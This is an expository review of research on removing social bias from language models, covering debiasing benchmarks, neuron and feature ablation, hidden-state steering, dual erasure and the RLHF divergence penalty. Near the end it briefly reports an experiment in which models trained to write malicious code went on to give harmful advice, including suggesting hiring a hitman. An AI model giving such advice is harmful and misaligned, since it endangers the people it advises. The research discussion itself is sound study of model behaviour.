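Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) reached fairly pessimistic conclusions in an early comparison of removal methods, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They tested five methods on GPT-2 and three models that fill in blanks. Two methods continue a model's training, one on text with swapped group words and the other with more of the network randomly switched off. Two others subtract directions from the model's vectors. The fifth, Self-Debias, has the model continue a prompt that introduces discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of words that the prompt made more likely.

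One of the tests, StereoSet, offers three ways to complete a sentence such as "our housekeeper is ...": "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) and "computer" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences in which the model prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50% is ideal. The language-modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one.

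SentenceDebias, which subtracts directions from the hidden states, lowered GPT-2's gender stereotype score from 62.65% to 56.05%, while training on swapped text raised it to 64.02%. The methods were less consistent for race and religion, and only two of the five lowered BERT's score for race. Self-Debias did best overall, although it changes neither the weights nor the hidden states.

Meade and colleagues also found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a method had reduced bias. A model that chose words at random would have a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so any edit that makes predictions noisier can look like a reduction in bias. The methods had little effect on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but developers usually fine-tune a model for each GLUE task, which can repair some of the damage.

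In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained probes to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The probes were right about 73% and 80% of the time, respectively. D'Souza then estimated each neuron's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the probe's accuracy when neurons are added in random order. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input lowered its accuracy to chance.

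Switching off the 400 highest-ranked neurons in the models themselves hardly changed the stereotype score, which fell from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama and from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2. The language-modelling scores fell by less than 0.2 points. This doesn't show that removing a stereotype leaves language modelling unharmed, because the ablation reduced stereotyping so little.

D'Souza calls this a negative result and explains it by redundancy. A probe could already reach 73% accuracy from GPT-2's initial word vectors, and each layer adds to the running hidden state instead of replacing it, so the information can bypass the removed neurons. The functional explanation predicts such alternative routes. A simpler possibility is that the probe relied on information in these neurons that the model doesn't use.

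Average loss can also miss narrow damage when an edit does work. A large rise is good evidence of broad damage, but the rise can be tiny even if the model fails completely on the few sentences that depend on the deleted information, as in the invented example with nurses and engineers.

### General benchmarks

Some experiments have found that the parts of a model that contribute to bias are also used for other tasks. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used attribution patching to rank the connections between components in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They ranked connections by their effect on the total probability of positive words after a nationality, or of male words after a profession, among the ten most likely next words.

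To reduce bias, they kept the original prompt but replaced the values on the highest-ranked connections with those from a corrupted prompt. For "Afghan people are so", the corrupted version was "Emirati people are so", because the models had shown no bias about Emiratis. They replaced 400 connections in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They also tested how well the altered models judged whether sentences were grammatical and found the names of people, places and organisations in text. Each cell below gives the percentage change in bias, grammaticality judgement and name finding, in that order.

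| Prompt used to find the connections | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / 0.0 |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
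| "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

The results of Chandna and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that there is a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and keeping performance. In Llama-2, one edit reduced bias by 35% with almost no loss of performance, while in GPT-2 Large another reduced it by 1% and made grammaticality judgements 10% worse. If bias and grammar relied on the same parts of a model, we would expect larger reductions in bias to do more harm to grammar. Replacing hundreds of values with ones from a different sentence may also harm performance, whatever those connections normally carry. Repeating the edit on an equal number of random connections would help to show whether the harm comes from these shared parts or from the replacement itself.

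The experiment also bears on how models represent bias. Chandna and colleagues describe bias as concentrated in a few layers. This fits GPT-2 Small, where most of the important connections were in layers 2 to 6, better than Llama-2, where they were in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, nearly half of the model. The connections for nationality and for gender barely overlapped. Even adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality prompt changed most of the important connections, as did fine-tuning the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. These changes are hard to explain if every prompt about a nationality relies on the same stored item. The two gender prompts did share many connections, so a common source is more plausible for gender.

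Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited larger models in a more practical setting. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The models showed almost no bias when the prompt was simple and warned against discrimination. Even with the warnings still in the prompt, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12% when the researchers added details about the company from its careers page or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

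The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. This reverses the usual stereotypes about who belongs in a technical job, but race and gender still affected how the models evaluated individual candidates.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they calculated the average hidden state for each group at every layer. The difference between two groups' averages, after scaling each entry by how much it normally varies, gave a direction for race and another for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed every hidden state v as follows:

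v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If the averages for Black and white candidates were 3 and 5, the edit would move every hidden state to 4 along u. A simpler edit would set the position to 0, but this could be far from any value the later layers normally receive. In early trials, setting it to 0 left some Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

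Moving the states to the midpoint brought the difference in interview rates below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. Karvonen and Marks checked general ability with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and university subjects:

| Model | Points lost after the edit | Score before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% |
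| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% |

The edit also worked when the résumé contained no revealing name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. An edit based on one kind of cue therefore also neutralised the effect of another. This is good evidence that the models derive a common representation of race from different cues and use it in decisions. It isn't evidence of a stored stereotype, and Karvonen and Marks note that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving.

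### How much a small loss on a benchmark shows

Some of the small losses measured in such experiments may really be larger, because many researchers test few questions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports changes of between −1.5 and +2.5 points after steering models' hidden states to reduce dialect bias. The tests used 500 MMLU questions (sampling error about 3.5 points) and 200 mathematics problems (about 3.8 points), so a real loss of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses only 500 MMLU questions per condition, 100 from each of five subjects.

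Researchers can measure an edit's effect on the same questions more precisely by counting the individual answers that change than by comparing the two overall scores. If an edit turns 20 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right on a 500-question test, the net loss is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1. That result would still leave open whether the edit did any harm.

Most benchmark questions also have nothing to do with the deleted information, and adding more questions wouldn't fix that. Few questions about college biology or elementary mathematics depend on anyone's gender, so a model that could no longer tell that Anna is usually a woman's name would get nearly the same score on MMLU.

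Small benchmark losses are therefore good evidence that an edit did not disrupt the model as a whole. The 3.7-point loss in Gemma-3 12B suggests that MMLU can detect such disruption. But an edit is most likely to damage abilities that use the same information as the stereotype, and these benchmarks are insensitive to that damage.

### Tasks that need group information

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested those abilities in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt lists eight words, and the model has to write a label after each one. When the words are first names and the labels are races or genders, answering correctly requires knowledge about groups. When the words are professions, there is no correct answer, and Shan and Mueller treat an even split between the labels as ideal. They measure bias as the divergence between the model's answers and that split, averaged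 over 41 professions.

They then switched off sparse autoencoder features, 100 per layer, which they chose in different ways. Attribution picks the features that most affect the probability of the label the model is about to write. Correlation picks those whose activity most closely tracks a group. These are the results for features chosen with the name prompts:

| Labels | Features switched off | Accuracy on names | Bias for professions |
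|---|---|---|---|
| Race | none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | chosen by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race | chosen by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Gender | none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender | chosen by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender | chosen by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |

Attribution-based removal reduced racial bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. It reduced gender bias by 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. Shan and Mueller conclude that models use different mechanisms to recognise groups and to stereotype them. If so, the stereotype could lie in how later layers use group information, as in the mixed view.

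The result for race is substantial, but its interpretation is uncertain. Attribution had selected the features that most affected how the model labelled names by race, yet switching them off hardly harmed that task. Other features may be able to take over, or the selected features may do something more general. Shan and Mueller describe selected features that respond to dates, numbers, computer code and technical writing, and they suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links it to particular groups. But such features might also respond to the rigid format of the prompts, in which case removing them would change how the model fills in lists.

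A second version of the experiment makes this worry more serious. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation for race reduced accuracy on names and increased racial bias. If one stored stereotype produced the bias in both formats, we would expect ablation to reduce the bias in both. The opposite results fit better with the model using separate routes for separate tasks.

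The result for gender is weaker than the percentage suggests. Each profession appeared in only eight prompts, and nearly all the scores stayed the same. The scores for "cook", "CEO" and "supervisor" fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, which is enough to account for almost the whole change in the average. If the scores are in bits, a score falls by this much when one of seven or eight identical answers changes. The 6.1% reduction could therefore come from three answers out of 328.

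Better evidence comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the majority gender of the occupation. Switching off the gender features that attribution selected from the profession prompts raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and on the full set from 78.5% to 81.4%. Removing a bias can thus improve performance on a task that needs gender information, because the stereotype was causing mistakes. However, all the methods of choosing features produced similar gains, so it is unclear how much the choice mattered. Switching off the same features did harm on the labelling prompts, where it raised the perplexity of the model's output by 70.5%, compared with 3.4% for the race features that attribution selected from the name prompts.

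Another way to protect legitimate uses of gender is to specify what the removal method should keep. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) wanted a model to stop predicting "he" after "The salesperson laughed because" but to keep predicting it after "The king laughed because". They collected vectors for 219 professions with a stereotyped gender and for 13 pairs of words with a factual one, such as "king" and "queen". They edited the weights of about a third of the layers, in the upper half of the model, using a version of LEACE that spares directions in which factual gender is strong relative to the stereotype.

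To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after many words and estimated how much the difference depended on each word's stereotyped gender and on its factual gender. The percentages below, calculated from their estimates, compare ordinary erasure with the dual method:

| Model | Ordinary erasure: stereotyped / factual effect | Dual method: stereotyped / factual effect |
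|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −50% / −45% | −45% / −40% |
| Llama 2 13B | −60% / −51% | −51% / −36% |
| Llama 3 8B | −68% / −53% | −47% / −37% |

The dual method preserved some factual gender information, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter model. But every model still lost more than a third of its response to words like "king", and in the smallest model the dual method mainly erased less of both the stereotype and factual gender. In the edited layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the method removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype and 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The stereotype and factual gender overlap too much for this method to separate them cleanly.

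General performance changed less. In the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 19.68 to 19.90, and accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by 1.4 and 0.7 points. Llama 3 lost 3.6 and 2.0 points on the same questions. Perplexity alone would not have shown the loss of factual gender information in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that factual gender lay in a few directions with high covariance, while the stereotype was spread thinly over hundreds. In one layer, the method erased 712 directions and kept 12. If this is right, the stereotype does not lie along a single gender axis. Part of the contrast may come from the data, though, since 219 professions will vary in more ways than 26 words such as "king" and "queen".

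Their translation experiments give some support to a shared source. They edited a model using prompts for translating into German, then tested how accurately it chose genders for people in stereotyped and reversed roles. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of role shrank from 26.3 to 15.1 points in Czech and from 10.2 to 4.0 in Russian. If the model held the link separately for each language, an edit made with German prompts would not have had this effect. But the same edit widened the accuracy gap between men and women in Czech from 2.1 to 21.6 points.

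The edits barely changed quality scores for translation into English. A standard quality score fell from 86.7 to 85.1 for translation into German, where the model has to choose a grammatical gender for a doctor or a teacher, and from 89.7 to 88.5 for translation into Czech. Lost gender information could explain the difference, but the edits used prompts for translating into German and Czech and may have disturbed output in those languages in other ways.

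A weaker edit sometimes preserves more capability. *GGSS* (2026), which steers the hidden states of models that take images as well as text, reports that a moderate setting achieved most of the reduction in racial bias on multiple-choice questions and left the model able to recognise race nearly as well as before. This is expected on the mixed view, because a decision can stop depending on race before race becomes unreadable.

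Erasing more information about a person's group usually reduces capability more. When Simai and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B's final hidden state to switch a person's gender, a new probe's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 63.3% for the original gender and from 56.2% to 49.5% for profession. Two simpler steering methods left accuracy for profession unchanged but raised accuracy for the original gender to 94% and 99%.

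### When removing one bias increases another

The clearest failure in Shan and Mueller's experiments was on education. They asked the model to label each profession with a level of education, from high school to doctorate, and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Switching off the features chosen by attribution raised the divergence from 1.692 to 2.969, an increase of 75.5%. Before the ablation, the model labelled teachers with a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's degree 25% of the time, but afterwards it always chose a bachelor's degree. For counsellors, it went from choosing a master's degree 75% of the time to choosing a bachelor's degree 86% of the time.

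The model defaulted to a common answer whatever the profession, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Attribution selects the features with the most influence on the label, and for education these seem to include those that distinguish a counsellor from a developer. Without them, the model has little information to use except how common each label is.

The choice of target also helps to explain why the same method reduced racial bias. The target for race is the same even split for every profession, so a model can ignore the profession without scoring worse, whereas the target for education varies by profession, so a model that ignores it must score badly. Even for race, ablation can increase bias if it makes the model default to a single label. Removing the features that attribution and correlation both selected from the name prompts nearly doubled racial bias, from 0.910 to 1.784.

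Removing features chosen by correlation worked better for education and reduced the divergence by 30.7%. These features track the labels but have less influence on the final choice, so removing them spread the answers out without erasing the differences between professions. The answers didn't improve for every profession, however. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral-level degree, but after the ablation it gave them a bachelor's as their highest degree 29% of the time, which is rarely true of American lawyers.

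Removing features reduced some other biases and increased others. The ablation of attribution features that made education bias worse also reduced gender bias by 9.7% and racial bias by 9.4%. Removing the correlation features reduced gender bias but raised racial bias by 3%. Even the successful ablation for race made answers more balanced for engineers and sheriffs but less balanced for janitors and carpenters.

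Other researchers have looked for such side effects across whole categories of bias. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) calls them bias spillover and presents a direct way to measure them by training three models against gender bias alone and testing them on nine sensitive attributes before and after. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing bias in one of four categories significantly changed bias in others, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Its results suggest that religion is especially entangled with the other categories, perhaps because the models don't clearly separate religious bias from racial bias. It proposes treating the most independent categories first. An edit tested only on its target category could therefore leave a model more biased overall without anyone noticing.

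### Post-training as a form of removal

Developers of commercial chatbots rely mainly on post-training to reduce bias. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from people's comparisons to score answers as they would. Training then raises the following quantity:

average score − β × divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original. If training found the best possible balance, the probability of each answer y to a prompt x would be proportional to

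original probability of y given x × exp(score of y / β)

Suppose two answers about a nurse differ only in the pronoun, and the original model writes "she" nine times as often as "he". For the two answers to be equally likely after training, the score for "he" would have to be higher by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. If raters like both answers equally, the ratio stays at nine to one. The penalty thus tends to preserve a stereotype wherever raters do not object to it. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback greatly improved what GPT-3.5 wrote about African Americans but hardly changed its response to their dialect. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, because a change learned from one prompt can spread to others through shared weights.

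Resnik uses the penalty to argue that post-training can't remove harmful bias at its roots, because pushing a model far enough from its original version to do that would also destroy useful structure. He adds that raters follow instructions written by developers, and that post-training therefore replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller group.

He describes the penalty as keeping the model's weights close to their original values. In its standard form, it instead compares the model's answer probabilities with those of the original model, and this matters for his argument. If two models give every answer the same probability, they incur the same penalty, even if one has lost the association between nurses and women and the other still has it but suppresses it in the last layer. The penalty therefore allows deep removal but doesn't favor it over suppression.

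Resnik also cites an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code. The models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, and one suggested that a person tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman. The experiment supports Resnik's point that developers can't foresee the effects of a narrow change. But it also shows that training on a narrow task can change more than a model's surface behavior, which makes it less plausible that post-training can only cover up what a model learned from web text.

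The ablation experiments count against part of Resnik's argument. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions, and three of their four models lost about 1 point or less on MMLU, so reducing a harmful bias doesn't always require a large loss of general ability. Limisiewicz and colleagues partly separated stereotyped gender from factual gender, although Resnik holds that models have no basis for the distinction. People supplied the distinction through lists of words, and the models' vectors reflected it well enough for an edit to treat the two differently.

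His comparison with squeezing a balloon is partly right. Removing one bias often changes others, as he predicts, but the total isn't fixed, because some edits reduced several biases at once. He could reply that researchers only measure the biases they think of, so a problem may have moved somewhere nobody has looked. These experiments can't rule that out. Karvonen and Marks, for example, compared only two races and two genders, and they did not test whether the edited models could still work out whom a pronoun refers to or treat older applicants fairly. The largest model edited in these studies has 27 billion weights, and outside researchers can't make such edits to commercial models whose weights are secret.
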